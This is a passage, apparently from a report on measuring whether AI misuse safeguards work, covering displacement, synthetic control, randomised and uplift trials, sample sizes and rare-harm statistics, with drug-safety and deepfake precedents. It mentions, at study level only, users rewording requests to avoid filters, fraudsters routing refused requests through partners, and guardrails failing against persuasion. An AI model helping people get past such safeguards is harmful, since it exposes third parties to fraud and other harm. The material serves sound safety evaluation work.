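The estimate can also depend on whether researchers compare counts or percentages. Suppose scams fell from 100 to 70 in the region with the check and from 200 to 180 in the comparison region. Subtracting the comparison region's fall of 20 from the other region's fall of 30 gives 10 scams prevented. If researchers instead assume that scams would have fallen by the same 10% in both regions without the check, they would expect 90 scams in the region with the check, which gives 20 prevented. Data from before the check may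 show whether the two regions tend to change by similar counts or similar percentages, so researchers should choose a method before they see the result.

### When harm moves into the comparison group

Some fraudsters may respond to the check by moving their operations to the region without it. Each scam that moves counts twice in the estimate, because it lowers the total in one region and raises it in the other. If the check removes n scams from its own region and m of them move to the comparison region, the estimated reduction is n + m, but the true net reduction is n − m.

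An estimate of 20 could therefore mean that the check removed 15 scams and five of them moved to the comparison group, for a net reduction of 10. It could also mean that the check removed 10 and all of them moved, for no net reduction. Displacement into the comparison group makes a safeguard look more effective than it is, overstating the reduction by twice the number of incidents that move.

Protection can also spread to the comparison region, which biases the estimate the other way. If the check breaks up a fraud ring that worked in both regions, scams fall in both. The evaluator then mistakes part of the benefit for a decline that would have happened anyway.

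A distant comparison region is less likely to receive displaced fraud but also less likely to share trends with the region being studied. One compromise is to use a distant region for the comparison and separately track the places where fraudsters would most likely go.

### A staggered launch on Change.org

Companies often launch features country by country, which can create a comparison group with little extra work. In October 2023 the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool, and Australian users got it eleven weeks later. A developer could evaluate a safeguard by staggering its release in the same way.

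*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared 237,020 petitions from the 65 weeks before anyone had the tool with 42,111 from those eleven weeks. It left out the 26 weeks of testing in between because the researchers couldn't tell which users had access. Before the tool arrived, petitions in Australia and the other three countries had followed parallel trends in style and results.

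The tool raised the median petition length from 110 words to about 164, but it did not make petitions more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −6.4 to +1.3). That is fairly good evidence against a large improvement, but it doesn't establish whether the tool did any harm. A safeguard study with an interval this wide could easily fail to distinguish a useful safeguard from a useless one.

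The method did not work for every outcome. The number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries before the launch, so Corpus and colleagues had to use a forecast from earlier data instead. A developer planning a staged rollout can check whether regions have followed similar trends before choosing among them.

Relying on one comparison country is also risky. For example, Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, which could have affected petitions there. The researchers repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India as additional comparisons and got consistent results.

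They also compared people by whether they had access to the tool, not by whether they used it. Comparing users with non-users would have mixed the tool's effect with other differences between the people who chose to use it and those who didn't. An evaluator of an age check should similarly count everyone the check covers, including those who leave when asked for proof of age. If a developer introduces a safeguard first in the regions where misuse is rising fastest, the trends in those regions and the others are not parallel. Assigning the order at random would avoid this problem.

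### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a brand of slow-release oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma. Each pill held up to 12 hours' worth of the drug, and people who crushed it could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. This changed the product itself, so it is more like a refusal trained into an AI model than like a REMS. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to a national survey. Over the same years, the US death rate from heroin overdoses more than tripled.

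The new pill reached every state at once, so no state could serve as an untouched comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, which ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The change should have mattered more where more people misused the drug. Their model was

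Y(s,t) = A(s) + B(t) + d(t)·M(s) + error

Y(s,t) is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t. A(s) allows for lasting differences between states, B(t) for changes that affect the whole country in a given year, and M(s) is the state's earlier misuse rate. The important term, d(t), measures how strongly earlier misuse predicts heroin deaths in each year, compared with 2009. It stayed near zero before the new pill came out and started rising the year after.

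Alpert and colleagues estimated that each percentage point of OxyContin misuse that the new pill removed led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. They calculated that the new pill could explain up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013, but found no effect on total overdose deaths. The 80% figure is less certain than the comparison between states because every state had some OxyContin misuse, so nobody could observe heroin deaths in a state that the new pill didn't affect.

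Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar conclusion partly from the timing. They tested every possible date from 2009 to 2011 for a break in the trend. Oxycodone prescriptions most likely stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths most likely began climbing in September. None of seven other opioids showed a significant downward break at that time, so a general crackdown on prescribing is a less likely explanation.

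They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone supply and heroin deaths had each been above or below the median. Heroin deaths accelerated most in the group where both had been high. Growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids slowed in every group except that one. This suggests that displacement depends on how easily people can get the substitute.

Evans and colleagues found no significant break in the national trend for combined opioid and heroin deaths. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the test could have missed a modest benefit.

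### Which drug did people switch to?

The most serious challenge is that both studies left out a substitute, generic oxycodone, which people could still crush. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) used sales records that became public after a newspaper won a court order. These records were the first to separate OxyContin from other oxycodone nationwide. OxyContin made up only 3% of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest was generic.

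Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas, accounting for earlier exposure to both OxyContin and generic oxycodone. In areas with high OxyContin misuse, generics replaced roughly 68% of the lost OxyContin sales. Exposure to generics predicted later heroin deaths, while exposure to OxyContin did not. When they removed generics from the model, OxyContin exposure predicted heroin deaths, as in the earlier result. Misuse of both tended to be high in the same places, so researchers who measured only OxyContin could attribute the effects of generics to it.

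This evidence isn't conclusive, because the national drug-use survey behind the study didn't directly measure misuse of generic oxycodone. Zhang and Guth used reported misuse of Percocet and two similar brands as a stand-in, arguing that people often call generic pills "Percs." They then multiplied state misuse rates by local sales to estimate exposure in each area. When a model includes two closely related measures, the more accurate one can absorb the other's effect. This may partly explain why the study found a stronger effect for generics.

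Opana ER, another legal opioid, also played a part. It was a strong slow-release drug that people could still crush until February 2012, when its maker changed it too. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that by January 2012 the growth in Opana ER use equalled about 41% of the national fall in OxyContin use. Heroin deaths then rose further in states that had used a lot of Opana ER. The paper estimates that heroin deaths might have grown by up to 33% less between 2009 and 2016 if Opana ER had not been available as a step between OxyContin and heroin. In its account, some people took an extra year or two to move to heroin, so a study that stopped in 2011 would have missed them.

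Other evidence on heroin is mixed. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third chose heroin. But *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (2020) used national survey data on people who had misused painkillers and found no significant effect on heroin use. Heroin users often hide their use in surveys, so the death data probably deserve more weight.

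The new pill probably did push some people to heroin, but the 80% estimate looks too high as a central guess. Which drug people switched to matters less for net harm, because Zhang and Guth, like the two earlier teams, found no overall reduction in opioid deaths. The longer-run effects may be worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* reports that deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine later rose more in states that had more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, used the same state-level approach and found increases in drug arrests and vehicle theft. Both studies measured exposure by OxyContin misuse, so the objection about generics applies to them too.

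In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers could not separate the effect of Purdue's revamped OxyContin pill from the effects of crackdowns on clinics that sold opioids freely and the spread of heroin and fentanyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). Ten years of data and several careful studies had not produced an agreed estimate, partly because Purdue changed the pill everywhere within days. If Purdue had introduced the new pill in some states first, the others could have served as a comparison group, although people could have carried the old pills across state lines.

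### Synthetic control and the closure of MrDeepfakes

Sometimes no single comparison follows the right path, but a blend of several does. A synthetic control is a weighted average of comparison units:

S(t) = w1·Y1(t) + w2·Y2(t) + … + wn·Yn(t)

The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Researchers choose them so that the blend matches the affected unit as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in each later week is the affected unit's actual figure minus S(t). The method assumes that the event doesn't affect the comparison units, and that the blend would have kept tracking the affected unit if the event hadn't happened.

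Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used this method to study AI-made sexual images of real people. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down after losing a service provider.

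The researchers tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, which gave them 23 weeks of data after the vote. Two were sexual image forums that they did not name. The third was 4chan, an anonymous message board, where they studied a section for adult requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images. They compared this section with other pornographic sections on 4chan. They counted contributors as new if they had not posted for at least two months.

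| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
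| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

In a placebo test, researchers pretend that the event happened to each comparison section in turn. For each case, they compute how much worse the blend fits after the event than before it, then rank the real case against the pretend ones. The p-value is the real case's rank divided by the number of cases. On 4chan only nine comparison sections were suitable, so counting the real case, the p-value could not go below 0.1, however large the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat 0.1 as significant, but the usual threshold is 0.05, so the 4chan result is better read as suggestive. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its sections were still recovering when the House voted.

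Website A has a different problem, which is that its posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March. The researchers reran the analysis from that date and got a similar gap of 762.7 posts a week. The rerun shows that the rise was real and lasted, but it doesn't identify the cause.

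Displacement from MrDeepfakes alone also seems too small to explain the gaps. That site had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts a week. Its extra new contributors over 23 weeks add up to about 2,560, more than MrDeepfakes had in total, although someone who returned after a long break could be counted twice. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last year, and some of its viewers may have started posting elsewhere, but something else probably contributed to the gaps.

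Better image generators could explain part of the increase. They would increase posts in sections for AI images but not in ordinary pornography sections, so the synthetic control would not account for their effect. The "AI-generated" tag on Website B was also fairly new, and some of its growth may have come from users learning to apply it. However, if former MrDeepfakes users also posted in the comparison sections, the synthetic control would be too high and the estimated increase too small.

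Even a perfect synthetic control could not have separated the law's effect from the closure's, because the two events came a week apart and the data are weekly. The vote may also have led the service provider to drop MrDeepfakes, though nobody has confirmed this. The two events could easily have had opposite effects on the other sites, with the law deterring some people from posting and the closure sending others there. A gap of 737 posts could reflect 737 displaced posts and no deterrence, or 1,000 displaced and 263 deterred.

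The study is good evidence that activity on these sites did not collapse after the vote, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the increases. It provides little evidence about enforcement, because the researchers found no sign that the sites were removing images under the law.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Some safeguards apply only above a fixed threshold, so researchers can use a regression discontinuity study, which compares cases just above and just below it. Suppose a developer suspends every account with an automated misuse score of 0.90 or more. Users who score 0.89 and 0.91 are probably much alike, but only the higher scorers lose their accounts. If later fraud reports average 8 per 100 people just below the threshold and 5 per 100 just above it, suspension prevented an estimated 3 reports per 100 people.

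Researchers fit a line to the cases on each side of the threshold and measure the jump between the lines there. They assume that, without the suspensions, harm would have changed smoothly across the threshold. That assumption fails if something else happens at the same score, such as a review by staff, or if users can control their scores. An unusual cluster of accounts just below 0.90 would be a warning sign of such control. An age limit of 18 is a harder case, because many other things change at 18 and teenagers can misstate their age.

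Evaluators would need to track people rather than accounts. Otherwise, a suspended user who opens a new account with a low score could add to the harm counted below the cut-off, again displacing harm into the comparison group. The estimate also applies only near the threshold, so a comparison around 0.90 can't show the effect of suspending accounts that score 0.99, which may cause most of the harm.

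### Open-weight models as substitutes

People who want to make harmful images already have a substitute for safeguarded models. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that people have adapted open-weight image generators into tens of thousands of variants for making intimate images, mostly of women. Specialised apps let people without technical skills make such images too. Communities also move, as when many members of Reddit's main deepfake forum went to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum in 2018.

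For abilities that only the newest closed models have, the delay before open-weight models catch up limits how much a safeguard can achieve. Bengio and colleagues put the delay in late 2025 at less than a year and shrinking, so a few months is now a reasonable guess for many abilities. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard on a new model prevents 10 serious frauds a month until an equally capable open-weight model appears and every fraudster switches to it. The safeguard prevents 120 frauds if the delay is twelve months and 30 if it is three.

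The assumption that everyone switches is probably too pessimistic. Running a large model takes equipment and some skill, and the OxyContin studies suggest that displacement is weaker where the substitute is harder to get. Evaluators could test this as Evans and colleagues did with heroin, by comparing places or groups where open-weight tools were already popular with those where they weren't.

Measuring displacement requires looking at other companies' chatbots as well as open-weight models. The closest substitute for one company's chatbot may be another company's chatbot with weaker safeguards, just as generic oxycodone was a closer substitute for OxyContin than heroin was. Users of these alternatives also make a poor comparison group, because displaced users join that group.

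Developers can't see how people use a model on their own computers, and download counts don't show this either. Measuring the harm to victims is more practical. For example, fraud losses reported to banks include displaced harm, because they count fraud committed with any tool. This method works best when offenders and victims are in the same region. If a safeguard in one country prevents fraud against people in another, fraud also falls in the comparison group, and the safeguard looks less effective than it is.

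## Randomised trials of safeguards and of AI assistance

Comparing regions or websites shows a safeguard's effect only if harm would have followed the same trend in each of them without it, and evaluators can never fully check that. Assigning the safeguard at random removes most of this problem, because the groups then differ only by chance at the start, even in ways nobody has measured. Any later difference in harm comes from the safeguard or from chance, and a statistical test can show how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

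### What to randomise

| Randomised | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Half of new accounts get a stricter scam filter | People in one group can help people in the other |
| Groups or regions | Some cities get an identity check | The trial needs more people, because members of a group resemble each other |
| Order of rollout | Every region gets the check, but a lottery decides when | No unprotected region remains at the end, so long-run effects are hard to measure |
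| A warning or prompt | Half of the accounts with suspicious activity get a warning | The trial measures the warning, not the rules behind it |

A randomised rollout, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, suits a developer that can't launch a safeguard everywhere at once. More regions have the safeguard in later months, so evaluators need to compare regions within the same month. Otherwise they could credit the safeguard with a general decline in fraud.

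### Randomised trials of drug safety measures

European regulators considered recommending randomised trials. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2021), a consultation draft on methods, had a section on them, but the final version (2024) lists no randomised design among its research methods.

Such trials are feasible, though. *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions* (Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt, 2011) randomised 151 Swedish primary care units to test letters about reporting side effects. *Data feedback and behavioural change intervention to improve primary care prescribing safety* (Guthrie, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2016) also randomised groups, to three arms. A review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, found seven randomised trials that showed doctors how they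 compared with their peers, and doctors changed their behaviour in four of them.

Researchers have randomised a measure similar to part of a REMS. Agarwal, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Mailing an At-home Disposal Kit on Unused Opioid Disposal*, tested whether patients who were posted a disposal kit after surgery were more likely to get rid of leftover pills. Since March 2025, companies in the opioid REMS have had to supply pharmacies with prepaid mail-back envelopes on request, according to Drug Topics (2024). A trial of those envelopes could use the same design, but it would need to be far larger to measure overdoses as well as disposal.

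The best example is a trial of warning letters about quetiapine, an antipsychotic. Doctors often prescribe it off-label to calm people with dementia, but studies have linked antipsychotics to falls, strokes and deaths in these patients. In 2015 the agency that runs Medicare picked 5,055 primary care prescribers, roughly the top 5% by volume. It sent half of them three letters saying their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and was under review. The other half got a placebo letter about an unrelated regulation.

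*Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) followed these prescribers' dementia patients until the end of 2018. The table shows the letters' average effect per 90-day period, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Patients in nursing homes | Patients living in the community |
|---|---|---|
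| Days of quetiapine | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.1) |
| Days of other antipsychotics | +0.4 (−0.2 to +0.9) | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.3) |
| Emergency department visit, percentage points | +0.3 (−0.3 to +0.8) | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) |
| Death, percentage points | 0.0 (−0.1 to +0.2) | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.0) |

Quetiapine use fell by 6.7% in nursing homes and 14.8% in the community. Harnisch and colleagues found no significant switch to other antipsychotics, but the evidence against switching is much stronger in the community, where the upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.3 days of switching, compared with a 1.5-day fall in quetiapine use. In nursing homes the upper limit is 0.9 days, which exceeds the 0.7-day fall, so other antipsychotics could have fully replaced the lost quetiapine use.

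The letters had no detectable ill effects on patients' health, but it is less clear that they improved it. The small fall in deaths in the community was just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of many outcomes that the researchers tested without correcting for the number of tests. The fall also looks too large for the change in prescribing. The share of patients taking quetiapine fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and about 4.2% of patients died in each period. If stopping the drug halved a typical patient's risk of dying, the overall death rate would fall by about 0.03 percentage points, a third of the estimate.

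This trial is probably the closest drug precedent for warning AI users whose accounts look suspicious. The agency targeted the heaviest prescribers, sent the control group a letter too, and had records that covered substitutes as well as the restricted drug. The follow-up was long enough to show that the effect in nursing homes was concentrated in the first 18 months, while the effect in the community lasted almost four years.

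Randomisation does not make up for weak measurement, however. *The Additional Value of an E-Mail to Inform Healthcare Professionals*, a Dutch trial from 2013, randomised 215 eye doctors and hospital pharmacists to get a letter about a drug's risk, with or without an e-mail from the regulator. Among the 40 people who answered the survey, 81% of the e-mail group knew the risk, compared with 47% of the others. Because most participants did not respond, randomisation no longer guaranteed that the groups being compared were alike.

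### Two questions that trials can answer

Most randomised trials of AI and misuse are uplift trials. They compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. A safeguard trial compares people who use a model with its safeguards on and people who use the same model with them off. Let p0 be the share of people who succeed at a task with ordinary tools, pU the share with an unsafeguarded model and pS the share with a safeguarded one. Then

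uplift = pU − p0

safeguard effect = pU − pS

remaining uplift = pS − p0

In a hypothetical example, 10% of people succeed with ordinary tools, 30% with the unsafeguarded model and 15% with the safeguarded one. The unsafeguarded model adds 20 percentage points, and the safeguard removes 15 of them, leaving five. An uplift trial of the unsafeguarded model would measure the 20-point increase, and one of the safeguarded model would measure the five-point increase. Neither would show the 15-point reduction, so researchers would also need a safeguard trial, or could instead run a single trial with all three groups.

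In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting uplift as a ratio, which would be 3 here. A ratio makes studies with different scoring systems easier to compare, but it hides how common success is, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% also gives a ratio of 3. They also want researchers to compare safety interventions. The minimum design they propose tests people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI as they would in real life, but it has no group with the safeguards switched off.

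### The laboratory trial of novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

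The main outcome was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Across tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so its result deserves less weight than the planned analysis.

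Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. This comparison is less trustworthy than it looks because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, and access to AI may have affected who kept coming.

The trial is only weak evidence about the biological risk from today's models, although some have at times cited it to show that AI adds little to that risk. Participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. Many participants also used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

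The trial provides even less evidence about safeguards, because no group used the models with their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, switched on. If the models had provided no uplift, the classifiers would have had no successes to prevent on these tasks. But the interval reaches 2.62, so the trial doesn't show that uplift was zero.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a trial using computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and sometimes did better than experts. Scale AI, which helped run the study, reports that refusals seemed to play only a small part. This suggests that the safeguards left a lot of uplift in place, though uplift might have been greater without them.

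### Comparisons with safeguards on and off

Direct comparisons of models with and without safeguards are rare, and the closest one concerns persuasion. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed conspiracy theories with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The standard version and a version without guardrails raised belief in the theories by very similar amounts. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect.

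This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's guardrails on that model gave little protection against this use. The evidence would be stronger if a single experiment had randomly assigned people to the two versions, since participants in separate experiments may differ. The experiments also measured belief, which is only indirectly linked to harm. Still, the accuracy instruction shows why such trials are worth running, since this simple safeguard seems to have worked where OpenAI's own had not.

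*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) compares biology assistants under several levels of restriction, using benchmark questions and no human participants. On one measure, it attributes a change of 55.3 points to the model provider's own refusals, and changes of −4.3 and 0.0 points to extra layers added afterwards. "Uplift" here means a change in benchmark scores, and the study makes no claim about what people could do. Like other technical tests, it can help researchers choose which safeguards to test in trials with people.

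### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10% of people complete a harmless stand-in task with an unsafeguarded model, and a developer hopes that a safeguard halves this to 5%. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = [1.960·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is 0.10, p2 is 0.05 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The value 1.960 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a safeguard with no effect would produce a significant difference one time in 20. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The formula gives (0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 435 people per arm.

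| Success without the safeguard | Success with it | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 58 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,673 |

The safeguard halves the success rate in every row, but the trial must be roughly ten times as large when success is a tenth as common, which makes trials impractical for very rare harms. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the fall from 10% to 5%.

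Their own trial ran into this problem. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and at those rates about 75 people per arm would have been enough. The tasks were much harder than expected. A larger pilot might have revealed this. An easier task might also have helped, but it may tell us less about dangerous tasks.

Randomising groups instead of individuals raises the required sample size further. The standard correction multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 20 people per group and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a trial that would have needed 435 people per arm needs about 850.

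Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for uplift trials, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would take about 720 people per arm in the main example. They also favour lenient corrections when researchers test many outcomes. This makes sense for uplift trials but not for safeguard trials, where a false positive would lead people to rely on protection that doesn't exist.

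Researchers cannot conclude that a safeguard is useless just because a trial found no significant difference. To test whether it is, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If 10% of people succeed and the limit is two percentage points in either direction, a trial needs roughly 3,850 people per arm for an 80% chance of confirming that a useless safeguard has a negligible effect.

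### When withholding a safeguard is acceptable

If a developer switches off a filter, most of the risk falls on third parties, such as the people a fraudster targets, who cannot consent to the trial as laboratory participants can. A developer therefore should not remove an established protection against severe harm, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, to find out whether it works. Hong and colleagues could run their models without classifiers because their tasks were stand-ins for dangerous ones, participants gave written consent, an ethics board approved the protocol, and outside experts assessed the risks of publishing.

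Withholding a safeguard is much easier to justify when it is new and might not work. The control group keeps every protection it already had, as the doctors who got the placebo letter did, and gets the new one later if it proves useful. A trial can also compare two plausible safeguards, so that everyone has one. Withholding is also easier to justify if the harm is minor and reversible. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the trial had induced.

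Developers should also decide beforehand what result would stop the trial early, and have someone outside the product team watch for it. If harm is much lower in the protected group, the control group should get the safeguard without waiting for the planned end date.

### Silent running and holdouts

Before launching a filter, a developer can have it score each request and record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This shows how often the filter would interrupt honest users and provides the baseline that many drug programs lacked. For severe risks, the developer can run the new filter on stored logs, or on live requests while an older filter keeps blocking.

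Running a filter silently, so that it flags requests without blocking them, can't show what people do after a refusal. To find out, the developer needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group for whom the filter keeps running silently after it starts blocking requests from everyone else. Evaluators can then compare later fraud among flagged users in the two groups.

Trials of a filter should follow each user from their first flag. The filter has not affected users before that point, so those flagged for the first time are alike in the two groups. After a first refusal, people in the blocked group may reword their requests and avoid a second flag, while people in the holdout carry on as before. Comparing all users with three flags, for example, would then mean comparing different kinds of people.

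Evaluators also have far fewer people to check for harm if they compare only flagged users. Suppose the filter flags one user in 100, blocking reduces fraud among flagged users from 10% to 5%, and other users commit none. An evaluator would have to check about 47,000 people per arm for fraud when comparing all users, but only 435 when comparing flagged users. The developer would still have to enrol about 43,500 people per arm to find that many flagged users.

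### Interference between users

The calculations so far assume that one person's safeguard doesn't affect anyone else's results. But a fraudster whose request is refused can ask a partner in the control group to make it. As with displacement into a comparison region, this makes the safeguard look better than it is. Randomising by payment card or verified identity is also better than randomising by account, because it makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account and be randomly assigned again.

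Laboratory trials have milder versions of the same problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants may share information and that the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. Hong and colleagues kept the two groups in separate spaces and blocked messaging apps and e-mail. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

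A trial meant to estimate net harm reduction should let people in the safeguarded group switch to another company's model (displacement) and count the results. A trial that blocks every other model instead measures how well the safeguard works when people can't switch, which usually overstates its net benefit.

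## Rare harms and reports of misuse

Rarer outcomes require larger trials, and no trial could be large enough to measure the gravest harms. Attacks that use an AI model to shut down hospitals or make a biological weapon might happen a few times a year worldwide, once in a decade, or never. Evaluators can count these incidents, or they can study reports of less serious misuse, which are far more common, but the number of reports depends heavily on who is looking for misuse.

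### Why counting incidents takes so long

Suppose AI-assisted attacks shut down hospitals four times a year, and a new safeguard halves this to two. If the attacks are independent of one another and the rate is steady in each period, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever its average, which gives a simple approximation for the years of data needed on each side of the safeguard's introduction:

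T = (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ [2(√λ1 − √λ2)²]

Here λ1 is the yearly rate before the safeguard and λ2 the rate after it. As in the formula for trials, 1.960 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. With rates of four and two, T is 7.85 ÷ 0.686, or 11.4 years, so the evaluator needs about eleven years of data before the safeguard and another eleven after it.

| Incidents a year before | Incidents a year after | Data needed on each side |
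|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 6 weeks |
| 40 | 20 | 14 months |
| 4 | 2 | 11 years |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 114 years |

With one year of data before the change and one year after, the evaluator would have roughly a 13% chance of detecting the fall from four to two. Even if the evaluator knew the old rate exactly, detecting the fall reliably would take almost six years of data after the change. Real attacks also come in clusters, because one gang may carry out several. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, it also doubles the years of data needed.

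Even combining many studies can leave too few cases to show whether a treatment causes a rare harm. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) reviews the evidence on a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that some researchers suspect of causing a rare form of sudden sight loss. In a pooled analysis of 69 randomised trials, 64 had no cases. The other five had eight cases among people on the drugs and four among people on comparison treatments. The odds ratio was 1.53, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 4.44, so the result is consistent with the drugs roughly halving the odds of sight loss or more than quadrupling them.

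### What a clean record can show

When no incident has happened, evaluators can use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on the yearly rate. If incidents happen at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n years with no incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

After three years without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, and after ten years, as high as 0.3 a year. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, a rate of 0.3 would mean an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Showing with the same confidence that attacks happen less than once a century would take 300 years without an attack.

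This bound applies to the rate with the safeguard in place, so it doesn't show that the safeguard lowered the rate. If there were also no incidents in the three years before the safeguard, the earlier rate could also have been anywhere from zero to one a year. This is the case for the filters that developers added in 2025 against help with biological weapons. The rule also assumes that the rate stays the same, which is doubtful when each new model can do more than the last, so three years without incidents on older models provide little reassurance about the next one.

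### Reports of suspected side effects

Drug regulators have long dealt with rare harms by collecting reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a drug injured someone. Regulators then search these reports for patterns. This is called spontaneous reporting because nobody systematically checks every patient.

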